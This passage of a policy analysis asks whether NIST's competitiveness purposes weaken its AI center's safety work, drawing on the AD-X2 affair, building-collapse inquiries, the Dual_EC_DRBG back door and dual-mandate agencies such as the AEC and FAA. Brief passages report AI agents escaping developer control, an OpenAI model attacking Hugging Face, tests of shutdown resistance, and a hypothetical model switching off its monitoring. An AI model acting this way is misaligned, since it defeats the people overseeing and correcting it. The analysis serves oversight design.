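The mission was rewritten in 2025 after a change of President, and Lutnick credited the President for it, so the administration is the most likely cause. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute at about the same time without any law like the NIST Act, which shows that a government can replace "safety" with "security" for reasons unrelated to section 271. The British case does less to explain the tasks that Lutnick added, such as securing American dominance of standards. Those tasks suit a Commerce Department laboratory with competitiveness among its purposes, and a Secretary of Energy might not have added them.

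The comparisons with China have two plausible causes, both from January 2025, when Trump took office and DeepSeek became famous. A Democratic administration might have ordered a similar evaluation, since the number of people using Chinese models was rising fast, but it might have been less eager to announce the result as a victory.

Events in AI best explain the government's sudden interest, in June 2026, in reviewing models before release. In April, Anthropic had judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding software flaws for general release. Such events don't explain why Trump passed over the center. Secrecy explains that better than the center's lack of legal power does, because the new system is voluntary too. Lutnick had told the center to lead *unclassified* evaluations, and the order called for a classified process, which the NSA was much better equipped to run. Rivalry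 among officials fits the reporting equally well, and both explanations could be true.

The center's budget probably limited how much it could do more than it determined what it did. Its $10 million a year is enough for a respected laboratory but not for the main office of a national review system. A larger center might have been harder to pass over, though the White House could also have asked for more money if it had wanted the center in charge.

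The NIST Act mattered most in the export controls, because it gave officials no power to compel a company. When they wanted to do so, they turned to a different statute and a different bureau. The center could advise on the safeguards, but people with other expertise and aims made the decision. A purpose clause about safety would not have changed that.

The October guidance comes closest to showing the effect of a single cause, AI incidents. The President and the NIST Act were the same as in 2025, and the center's official tasks had barely changed. Since then, AI agents had escaped their developers' control, including the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July. The guidance was the center's most direct work on loss of control. Incidents can apparently lead a body to return to safety work even when its mission statement emphasizes other goals. But the center also had a new acting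 director, and the government had just created the Force, so these changes may also have contributed.

The President's influence on the center is harder to separate from the Secretary's. Lutnick arrived with Trump, so the center's history contains no case of a new Secretary changing its mission under the same President. The effect of the NIST Act is even harder to judge, because the Act stayed the same throughout. Under a law that put public safety first, Lutnick might have written the same six tasks, or his lawyers might have persuaded him to drop two or three.

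The public record also leaves out any tests whose results the center could not release. If its staff spent the summer of 2026 checking whether American models resist shutdown, the results may be in a classified file or with the developers. In that case, a count of the center's publications would make its work look more commercial than it was.

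## How safety work has fared inside NIST

NIST's longer history is a better test of how much the NIST Act's purposes matter. In 1953, 35 years before Congress added the competitiveness purposes, a Commerce Secretary forced out the agency's director over a battery additive. Since 2002 NIST has investigated building failures under a separate law that has a safety purpose. In 2006 it approved a cryptographic method that the National Security Agency (NSA) may have deliberately weakened.

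### The battery additive

In the early 1950s NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, tested some commercial products for agencies that could act on the results, including the Federal Trade Commission, which policed misleading advertising, and the Post Office, which could stop a fraudulent business's mail. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's history of itself, puts the cost of this work in 1952 at $25,000, or 0.05 percent of the bureau's budget. The bureau had no power over manufacturers and usually published its findings about a class of products without naming brands.

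Even so, the bureau had already annoyed one set of businesses. In late 1945 two magazines praised a waterproofing paint called Aquella and misreported the bureau's tests of it. The director, Edward Condon, wrote a letter correcting them, and more than 20,000 people asked for copies. The governor of Georgia complained on behalf of would-be distributors, and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace retracted the letter, even though nobody had disputed the test results.

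The next dispute, which was far worse, was over AD-X2, a powder that California businessman Jess Ritchie sold as a way to revive dying car batteries. It was mostly sodium and magnesium sulfates, and the bureau had been testing such additives since 1919 without finding one that helped. Ritchie insisted that his was different and organized a letter-writing campaign. By early 1952, 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau about AD-X2, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024).

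Allen Astin, then acting director, agreed to a test based on a procedure Ritchie supplied. The staff treated half the batteries, and only Astin knew which half. A panel that included Ritchie's people then examined plates from ten batteries and could not tell the treated ones from the others. The bureau reported no benefit. Ritchie replied that its scientists had ruined the test by changing the rule for adding water.

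Staff of the Senate's small business committee asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for another test. They announced the results in December 1952 with a commentary by a chemist Ritchie had hired. The chemist wrote that the tests fully supported the manufacturer's claims, but MIT's team had drawn no conclusion about the product's commercial value. The bureau checked eight of MIT's findings and could confirm only one, an effect on the size of bubbles in acid too weak for normal driving.

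The Post Office issued a fraud order against Ritchie's company on February 24, 1953. The new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, a former president of the National Association of Manufacturers, asked for the order to be withdrawn, and the postmaster general suspended it after three days. Assistant Secretary Craig Sheaffer stopped the bureau from giving the public any information about battery additives. On March 24 Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted him to resign. A week later Weeks told senators that the bureau had not been objective enough because its scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place".

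The law did not protect Astin's job, since the director served at the President's pleasure, but the Visiting Committee it created gave him some influential allies. This committee of outside scientists reviewed the bureau each year, and one member, Detlev Bronk, was also president of the National Academy of Sciences. Weeks wanted the Academy to review the battery tests, but Bronk refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime. As many as 400 employees were threatening to quit, some of them from divisions that developed guided missiles, and scientific societies were protesting. Weeks agreed to keep Astin on April 17, a day before the resignation was due to take effect, and reinstated him permanently in August after the Visiting Committee unanimously recommended it.

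Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the Academy's reviewers called the bureau's tests "excellent" and agreed that the evidence supported its view of AD-X2. Ritchie still kept his business. The Post Office canceled its fraud order, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1956. As far as NIST's historians could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on the bureau's publications about battery additives. A second review, led by the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed that the Secretary and the director divide responsibility for policy on testing commercial products. The bureau eventually stopped such testing.

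Martin (2025), a historian of science at Durham University, calls the outcome a political and institutional victory that did not depend on winning the factual argument. At the time, the physicist Gaylord Harnwell suggested making the bureau an independent agency if being in the Commerce Department exposed it to commercial pressure, but Congress made no changes.

AD-X2 was useless rather than dangerous, so the episode is a test of whether the bureau could publish an unwelcome finding about a product, and only indirectly a test of safety work. It still weakens the case for blaming the 1988 purposes. Before the bureau's statute mentioned competitiveness, Wallace and Weeks, who served presidents of different parties, each withdrew accurate information that was bad for business. A Secretary who wanted to do the same today could cite section 271, but the temptation would exist without it.

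The bureau kept its director and its reputation, but it stopped the kind of product testing that had caused the trouble. This may be the part of the history most relevant to the AI center, whose main work is evaluating specific companies' products.

### Collapsed buildings

The first engineers to study the 2001 World Trade Center collapse could not demand the building plans or stop the steel from going to recyclers. Congress responded with the National Construction Safety Team Act, and Building Design+Construction's *Federal agency gets authority to probe building failures* reported that the act was expected to overcome the problems of that investigation.

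The purpose of investigations under Congress' *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002) is "to improve the safety and structural integrity of buildings in the United States". Each team must establish the likely technical cause of a failure, evaluate the evacuation and emergency response, and recommend improvements to codes and further research. The subpoenas and rights of entry serve those duties. So do several provisions that make a finding hard to bury:

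- A team must publish its report within 90 days of completing an investigation.
- NIST must then promote the recommendations, although it cannot require anyone to adopt them.
- An advisory committee reviews the teams' work and reports to Congress every year, and Congress exempted it from the rule under which such committees normally expire.

Congress also wanted people to be candid with the investigators, but it protected them more narrowly than H.R. 9363 would protect AI companies. NIST must keep voluntarily provided safety information confidential if releasing it would discourage others from coming forward and the information is not directly related to the failure under investigation. If an engineer mentioned a similar crack in another building, NIST could keep that private, but it could not use this provision to withhold what the engineer said about the building that fell.

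The Act also has gaps. It authorizes the Director to send a team but does not require it, and it provides no money, only permission to use funds that other laws authorize. The teams do not assign fault. The National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee's *NIST NCSTAC 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes public frustration about this and attributes the restriction to an explicit prohibition in the statute. The 2002 text contains no explicit prohibition, though it limits the teams' duties to technical questions.

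Congress applied the new powers to the World Trade Center inquiry, which was already under way. NIST made 30 recommendations about the towers in 2005. Most American states and cities use model codes from the International Code Council, a private body. In 2008 the council approved 23 code changes based on NIST's recommendations, including an extra exit stairway in very tall buildings. The changes do not match the recommendations one for one, so it is unclear how many recommendations entered the codes. States and cities decide for themselves whether to adopt a new edition.

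Later inquiries show how slow this route can be. NIST reported in 2014 on the tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri, in 2011. According to NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Act Annual Report* for fiscal 2025, the agency then led work on tornado hazard maps, which appeared in the 2022 edition of a national engineering standard. That standard now requires designers of certain buildings to consider tornadoes. The maps help carry out three of the 2014 report's recommendations, and NIST is still working on others.

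The Champlain Towers South inquiry has taken more than five years. About half of the condominium building in Surfside, Florida, fell during the night of June 24, 2021, killing 98 people. NIST set up a team six days later. The team examined two dozen possible explanations, built and tested full-scale copies of parts of the structure, and interviewed survivors. NIST (2026) announced in June that two connections between garage columns and the pool deck had failed about three weeks before the collapse. Their loads shifted to neighboring connections that were too weak to carry them.

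The team concluded that the building's safety margins had been too narrow since it was built in 1981. The design fell far short of the codes of the time, the codes themselves had limitations, and the builders had not followed the drawings. Added weight and corrosion narrowed the margins further. The team did not name the designer, but the finding is still candid because anyone can look up who designed the building. The team had not yet written its final report, which will contain its recommendations, so none had entered a building code. NIST had earlier expected to have a draft ready for public review in 2025.

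A lack of money has limited this work more visibly than hostility has. NIST spent about $5.76 million on the Champlain inquiry in fiscal 2025, more than half of the AI center's entire budget. The money came from a disaster appropriation that Congress had passed for 2023. When wildfires destroyed thousands of homes in Los Angeles in early 2025, NIST sent a preliminary mission and then decided against an investigation "due to resource constraints".

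NIST was paying for industry programs in the same year, so industry work may have crowded out safety in the Los Angeles decision. But neither NIST nor the advisory committee reports that officials moved money from one to the other, and NIST might have lacked the resources whatever its purposes were. The decision does show that NIST can leave a major disaster uninvestigated even when a law gives it a clear safety mission and strong powers.

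### A random-number generator the NSA may have weakened

Computers make secret encryption keys from random numbers. Anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys and read the messages. In 2006, NIST included a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in its cryptographic guidance.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point on the curve by a number but cannot feasibly reverse the operation. At each step the generator holds a secret number, s. It computes sQ and releases most of the result as its random output. It also computes sP and takes its next secret number from that. The method looks safe because an outsider who sees the output cannot work back to s.

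But suppose that whoever chose the points arranged for P to equal dQ, and kept the number d. The output gives away nearly all of sQ, and a computer can guess the few missing bits. Multiplying by d then gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

which yields the generator's next secret number. The holder of d can predict everything the generator produces from then on. Two researchers at Microsoft, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly pointed out this possibility in 2007. The NSA had supplied the points. Nobody has publicly proved that it kept such a number.

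The suspicion became a scandal in 2013, when news organizations reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The reports claimed that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to put a back door into the generator, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. Few people used the generator, because experts had long distrusted it, but the news damaged NIST's standing as an independent agency, as FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) noted.

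NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to investigate. This committee is the modern form of the one that had helped save Astin's job 60 years earlier. It assembled a panel of outside specialists, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. Kelsey (2015), one of NIST's cryptographers, later described how they presented their work to the panel and answered for it.

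The panel found that NIST had too few experts of its own in some areas of cryptography and had trusted the NSA too much. According to Threatpost, the panel also concluded that NIST should have paid more attention to outside criticism of the generator. The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) drew on these findings and advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and work more openly. It said NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it", as quoted in AFCEA's *Cryptography Advisory Group Addresses NIST Ties to NSA*.

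NIST had withdrawn its support for the generator in April 2014, three months before the committee reported. It had also published a draft of its procedures for developing cryptographic standards and asked for comments, according to Dark Reading. In February 2015 it told the committee how it would carry out the recommendations (NIST, 2015), and it completed the new procedures in 2016. The reforms were worthwhile, but they came seven years after the public warning about the generator, and only after a leak.

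No evidence connects this failure to NIST's competitiveness purposes. American companies had a commercial interest in a sound standard, because foreign customers avoid products that they suspect of containing an American back door. The pressure came from the NSA, which had far more expertise than NIST. The NIST Act requires NIST to consult the NSA, among other agencies, on computer security, but does not require it to accept their advice. NIST could have rejected the NSA's advice in 2006, but it had too few people with the expertise to explain why it should.

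The AI center is in a similar position when it depends on the security agencies' knowledge. If the NSA wanted to exploit a weakness in a widely used model and told the center that the weakness was harmless, the center's testers would need their own specialists and access to the model to know that the advice was wrong. A purpose clause that put security first would not help them, since the NSA could claim to be serving that purpose.

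### Specific mandates and general purposes

The building law protected NIST's work better than any general statement of purpose has. Sheaffer's order stopped the bureau's battery publications in March 1953 and apparently broke no law. An assistant secretary who gave the same order about a finished building investigation would be telling NIST to miss a deadline set by Congress, and the advisory committee could report this to Congress without the Secretary's permission.

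The duties in the 2002 Act probably contribute more to this than its safety purpose does. An order to delay a report on Champlain Towers South "until the analysis is complete" would fit the purpose of making buildings safer. It might also be lawful, because the 90-day reporting period begins only when the investigation ends. A fixed date for an interim report would partly close that gap.

Powers also matter because the party under scrutiny may not cooperate. Ritchie was eager to have the bureau test his powder, at least until he saw the results. The owner of a building where people have just been killed has good reason to say little, so investigators need a way to get the records. An AI company could welcome testing or resist it, depending on what it expects the testers to find. H.R. 9363 would give the center a duty to evaluate models, but it leaves access and publication voluntary, so the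 center would lack the provisions that make the building investigations hard to obstruct.

NIST's work on cryptography is the main reason for caution about specific mandates. NIST had a clear legal duty to develop security standards, but the quality of its work depended on advice from staff it had not hired, and the duty did not make that advice trustworthy. If Congress required the AI center to test for loss of control but left it dependent on the developers' engineers to design the tests, the center could deliver its report on time with the same weakness.

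Outside scientists helped in all these areas, with varying success. The Visiting Committee had influence in 1953 because Weeks needed something from one of its members. In 2014 it could investigate what had gone wrong, but NIST's reputation had already suffered. The building committee has praised NIST's investigations and pressed for more support, but it has not obtained the money for an investigation in Los Angeles. An advisory committee for the AI center would be cheap and probably useful, but a poor substitute for a budget.

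### Why frontier AI may be harder

The building law has never been tested as severely as Astin was. No public record shows a Commerce Secretary trying to suppress a team's findings, so the law's protections may look strong partly because nobody powerful has challenged them. Building investigators also arrive after a disaster, when the building has already been destroyed and the public wants answers. The AI center's most valuable findings would come before a release, when a company could lose sales and nobody had yet been hurt.

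These are also only a few episodes, and most of them are known because somebody complained. If NIST's purposes crowd out safety work, they may do so by leading managers to propose other projects, and a study that nobody proposed leaves no hearing transcript or letter of complaint. Better evidence would come from comparing the safety projects that managers asked for in NIST's internal budget requests over several decades with the ones they got.

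The industries also differ. Construction is spread across thousands of firms, few of which have much at stake in any one investigation. Ritchie ran a small company, yet he won over a Secretary and the staff of a Senate committee. A frontier AI developer has far more money and can also offer the government models, engineers and computing power, or withdraw them. The scientists who defended Astin mostly worked for universities, the government and companies with no stake in battery additives, whereas many of the people best qualified to defend an unwelcome test of a frontier model work for the companies that build such models.

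## Agencies told both to promote an industry and to keep it safe

Other federal agencies have worked for decades under a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to protect the public from its harms. Their records offer more evidence than NIST's few episodes do. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and reworded the purposes of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the Interior Department broke up its Minerals Management Service. Promotion distorted safety work, most clearly at the AEC. Separating the two jobs removed some of the causes of that distortion, but rewording the FAA's purposes seems to have changed very little.

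### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, largely because officials feared falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes a commissioner who warned of a "nuclear power race". The new law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to "encourage widespread participation" in developing and using atomic energy for peaceful purposes and to protect the public from radiation.

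The two duties soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers wrote that they lacked the information to say it could run there without danger to the public. While the agency was still reviewing the application, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional permit and refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

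Congress considered splitting the AEC after the permit dispute. Committee staff advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead wrote the safety advisers' role into law, ordered the AEC to publish the advisers' reports on license applications, and required public hearings. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they came in the same bill as the accident insurance it wanted for the industry.

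The AEC's later handling of emergency cooling is more relevant to NIST, because the agency failed as a laboratory as well as a regulator. By the late 1960s reactors had become so large that a melted core might break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on systems that would flood an overheating core with water. The AEC planned a test reactor to find out whether these systems worked, then moved money from that project and other safety research to breeder reactors.

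In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran small preliminary tests on an electrically heated core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water escaped through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. A real core was 12 feet long and the test rig differed from a power plant in other ways, so the result did not prove that the emergency cooling systems would fail. But the AEC was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor and was under pressure to license plants faster. Officials tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the congressional committee that the law required the AEC to keep "fully and currently informed". The NIST Act gives NIST's Director the same duty in the same words.

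News of the tests came out anyway. The AEC then held hearings that took up 135 days and exposed disagreements among its own experts.

In Walker and Wellock's account, anyone could see whether companies were building reactors, but safety was a matter of judgment. The AEC's officials found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that the industry would grow without help. Walker and Wellock do not portray these officials as indifferent to safety.

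James Schlesinger became chairman in 1971 and changed the AEC's tone, though its statute stayed the same. He told industry leaders not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He accepted a court ruling that forced the agency to take environmental reviews seriously, but by then much of the public had stopped trusting the AEC.

### What the 1974 split achieved

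President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The act divided the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Congress declared in the act that separating licensing from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest. It kept the Atomic Energy Act's 1954 sentence about encouraging participation but gave the NRC only the licensing and regulatory work.

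Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing plants to give safety primary consideration. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". When a safety problem affected several plants, NRC staff could label it "generic" and finish licensing a plant without solving the problem.

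The NRC had started with the AEC's regulatory staff, who brought their habits with them, so the finding is better evidence that a split works slowly than that it doesn't work. The split did completely remove the temptation to take money from safety research to pay for a breeder program, because the NRC had no such program.

The separation also lasted. Wellock and Boyle describe how the NRC and the Energy Department survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. But Congress can still change a separate regulator's direction. In 2024 it told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

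### The words Congress took out of aviation law

ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades in May 1996, killing 110 people. Lunken, in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, recalls that critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety and that the Transportation Secretary asked Congress to reconsider the agency's two roles. *104th Congress Public Law 264*, enacted that October, includes a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate".

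| Subject | Before October 1996 | Since October 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Top priority | Not in the FAA's list of public interests | "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| How to regulate | In the way that best promotes air commerce's "development and safety" | In the way that best promotes "safety" |
| Civil aeronautics | "promoting, encouraging, and developing" it | "encouraging and developing" it, "including new aviation technology" |
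| The Administrator's duty | Encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce | Encourage "the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" |

Much of the dual mandate survived, despite the section's title. The House also wanted to remove the promotional language from the Administrator's duty, but the negotiators adopted the Senate's version, which kept it. That duty is still in the U.S. Code, under the heading *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*.

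In their joint explanation of the new wording, the congressional negotiators wrote that they did not intend to alter the FAA's "current organization or functions". They wanted to deal with "any public perceptions" that promoting aviation might conflict with regulating it.

The FAA's later record is mixed. In 2008 whistleblowers told a House committee that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying planes overdue for crack inspections. Members of Congress criticized an FAA program that treated airlines as customers, which is how the NIST Act treats companies. But large American passenger airlines went more than nine years without a fatal crash, from February 2009 to April 2018. It is hard to credit that to the few words deleted from the law, or to argue that the words left in place made flying dangerous.

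### The 737 MAX

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each crash, a single faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, which caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX in 2017 and let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that these employees had conflicts of interest and that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. A review by aviation authorities from several countries found that too few FAA specialists had worked on the plane. But a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the system of delegating work to manufacturers was sound.

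After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the worldwide fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate, and the public first learned of it at a hearing in December 2019.

Making safety the FAA's highest legal priority was therefore not enough to prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The FAA's head even had protections that the director of the AI center would lack under H.R. 9363, including Senate confirmation and a five-year term. Congress never removed the promotional duty altogether, so the MAX case is not evidence of what effect that would have had. The inquiries mostly blamed delegation, pressure from Boeing and a shortage of expertise, none of which depends on a purpose clause.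 In December 2020, Congress responded by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, requiring manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems, and setting penalties for supervisors who interfere with safety work. The U.S. Code still listed "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics" among the FAA's aims in July 2026.

### An offshore agency split and rejoined by order

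Like the AI center, the Minerals Management Service had no founding law of its own. The Interior Department created it in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, collect the government's share of the proceeds and regulate drilling. The closest thing it had to a purpose clause was in the general law on offshore drilling, in which Congress calls for "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards". That wording did not change when the service was broken up.

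The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. By late 2011 the Interior Department had replaced its Minerals Management Service with one bureau for leasing, another for safety and an office for revenue. The environmental group NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* attributes the split to an independent commission, which found dangerous conflicts of interest in the old arrangement. But the department ordered the split in May 2010, about eight months before the commission reported.

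In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the usual story that the Minerals Management Service oversaw drilling weakly because it also collected royalties. He argues that its revenue collectors worked largely apart from its regulators, and that the service favored development mostly because presidents and Congress wanted more of it. If he is right, splitting the service did not address the main cause of weak oversight. Some evidence fits the usual story better. Interior's inspector general found that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from oil companies, which suggests that they had become too close to the industry. But that can also happen in an agency with only one mission.

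On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus back together as the Marine Minerals Administration. In the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he argued that operators' failures had caused the disaster and that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems. He cited both safety and the administration's "energy dominance" policy. The revenue office stayed separate to avoid conflicts of interest, although by Carrigan's account that separation was less important than the one between leasing and safety.

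Democrats and environmentalists objected to the merger, Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. According to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office whether the merger was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. They also questioned a proposal to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 percent.

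It is too early to tell whether offshore drilling will become more dangerous. The department says its stricter rules on well control and blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a runaway well, remain in force. It adopted those rules in the same years as the split, so it is very hard to tell how much the split itself improved safety.

The comparison with the NRC supports writing a split between promotion and safety into law, but only as a way to make it last. A Secretary undid the offshore split with a four-page order, while the nuclear split, which Congress wrote into law, has lasted more than 50 years.

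### What happens across many agencies

Famous cases of agencies with two missions are a biased sample, because disasters draw attention to the agencies that failed to prevent them. Carrigan tried to correct for this by comparing federal agencies more broadly, using the scores that the White House budget office gave to government programs under President George W. Bush. In the dissertation behind his book, he found that regulators with other jobs performed worse than those that only regulated, but that splitting them could make performance even worse.

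His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), argues that agencies with more programs did worse largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or firms. An offshore inspector, for instance, might need to shut down a rig owned by a company that a colleague was urging to drill more.

These results are correlations, which could arise because agencies with several jobs have harder jobs. The scores also measure program management rather than accidents. The comparison covers agencies that run competing programs, so it is weak evidence about an agency whose statute merely lists competing purposes.

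Separation also has drawbacks. Carrigan warns managers that putting one goal first can lead staff to neglect the others, while splitting the goals between agencies can leave nobody coordinating them. In *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), he uses a formal model to show that competing missions confuse an agency's priorities, but that keeping them together can still be better when the work needs coordination. He finds that coordination becomes more important just as the confusion becomes more harmful. In a Policy Perspectives interview, *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he advised against rushing to reorganize an agency after a disaster.

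In a passage quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), Berkeley law professor Eric Biber predicts that agencies will "systematically underperform" on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. Success on such goals is hard to see and therefore hard to reward. Biber (2009) develops the argument in *Too Many Things to Do*, focusing on agencies that manage public land. For example, a forest manager can measure timber sales more easily than the health of the forest.

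The prediction fits the AEC well, since officials could count reactors but not the accidents they had prevented. It also doesn't require corrupt or hostile officials, because ordinary managers who want to show results will drift toward the goal that is easier to measure.

### Which lessons apply to NIST

NIST does not license AI companies or enforce rules against them, so it cannot approve an unsafe model as the FAA approved the MAX. The AI center provides no legal protection, so if it neglected safety, the public would lose only a warning. NIST also builds no frontier models, whereas the AEC had its own breeder reactor program to defend. The conflict that Carrigan describes should be milder at NIST, because an agency that cannot punish companies can help them more easily. The conflict would grow if Congress gave the center binding powers and kept it at NIST.

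The 1974 split is a weak precedent for moving the center out of NIST, because Congress was separating reactor licensing from reactor promotion and NIST has no licensing role. The 1956 worry about recruitment applies more strongly, since very few people can test frontier models and two bodies would compete for them.

The emergency cooling tests are a much better guide to what could go wrong. The AEC chose which research to fund, decided how to describe an awkward result and tried to control who saw it. The center can do all of this without any regulatory power. If it found that a leading American model switched off its monitoring in a simulated office, the center's managers could truthfully object that the simulation was crude, just as the AEC could about a test with a nine-inch core. An alarming result from a crude test should lead to a better test, but the AEC had cut the money for one.

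Biber's prediction applies too. A Secretary can announce a figure like "eight months behind the American frontier." The center has no number that simple for the chance that a model escapes control, and developing one would take years of work with few visible results. Even a director with no interest in promoting American companies might spend the next dollar on the comparison with China.

A body without regulatory power can also falsely reassure people. In June, while the government was restricting Anthropic's models, the company publicly cited the center's researchers in support of its new safeguards. Customers may treat such praise as official approval, although the center tests only what it has the time and access to test.

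The MAX inquiries are relevant to how the center gets its expertise. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers because it had too few of its own. The center depends on developers for access to models, and Anthropic has also offered it staff and computing power. More money for its own specialists would make the center's testers less dependent on that help, but a clause putting safety first would not.

The 1957 reform of the AEC may be the easiest remedy to copy. Congress could require the center to publish its outside reviewers' advice on what to test, along with its reasons whenever it did not follow that advice. This would require no power over companies and need not reveal their secrets. It would also make it harder for the center to drop a line of research quietly, as the AEC did despite its duty to keep a congressional committee informed.

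Aviation also offers some support for keeping testers separate from regulators. The FAA set up a confidential reporting system for pilots in 1975, but pilots were afraid to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and people in aviation have since sent it more than a million reports. NASA's statute directs it to preserve American leadership in aeronautics, which evidently has not deterred pilots from reporting. But a pilot has little to lose by reporting a mistake once NASA removes the name, while an AI developer would be admitting to a flaw in a product it was about to sell.
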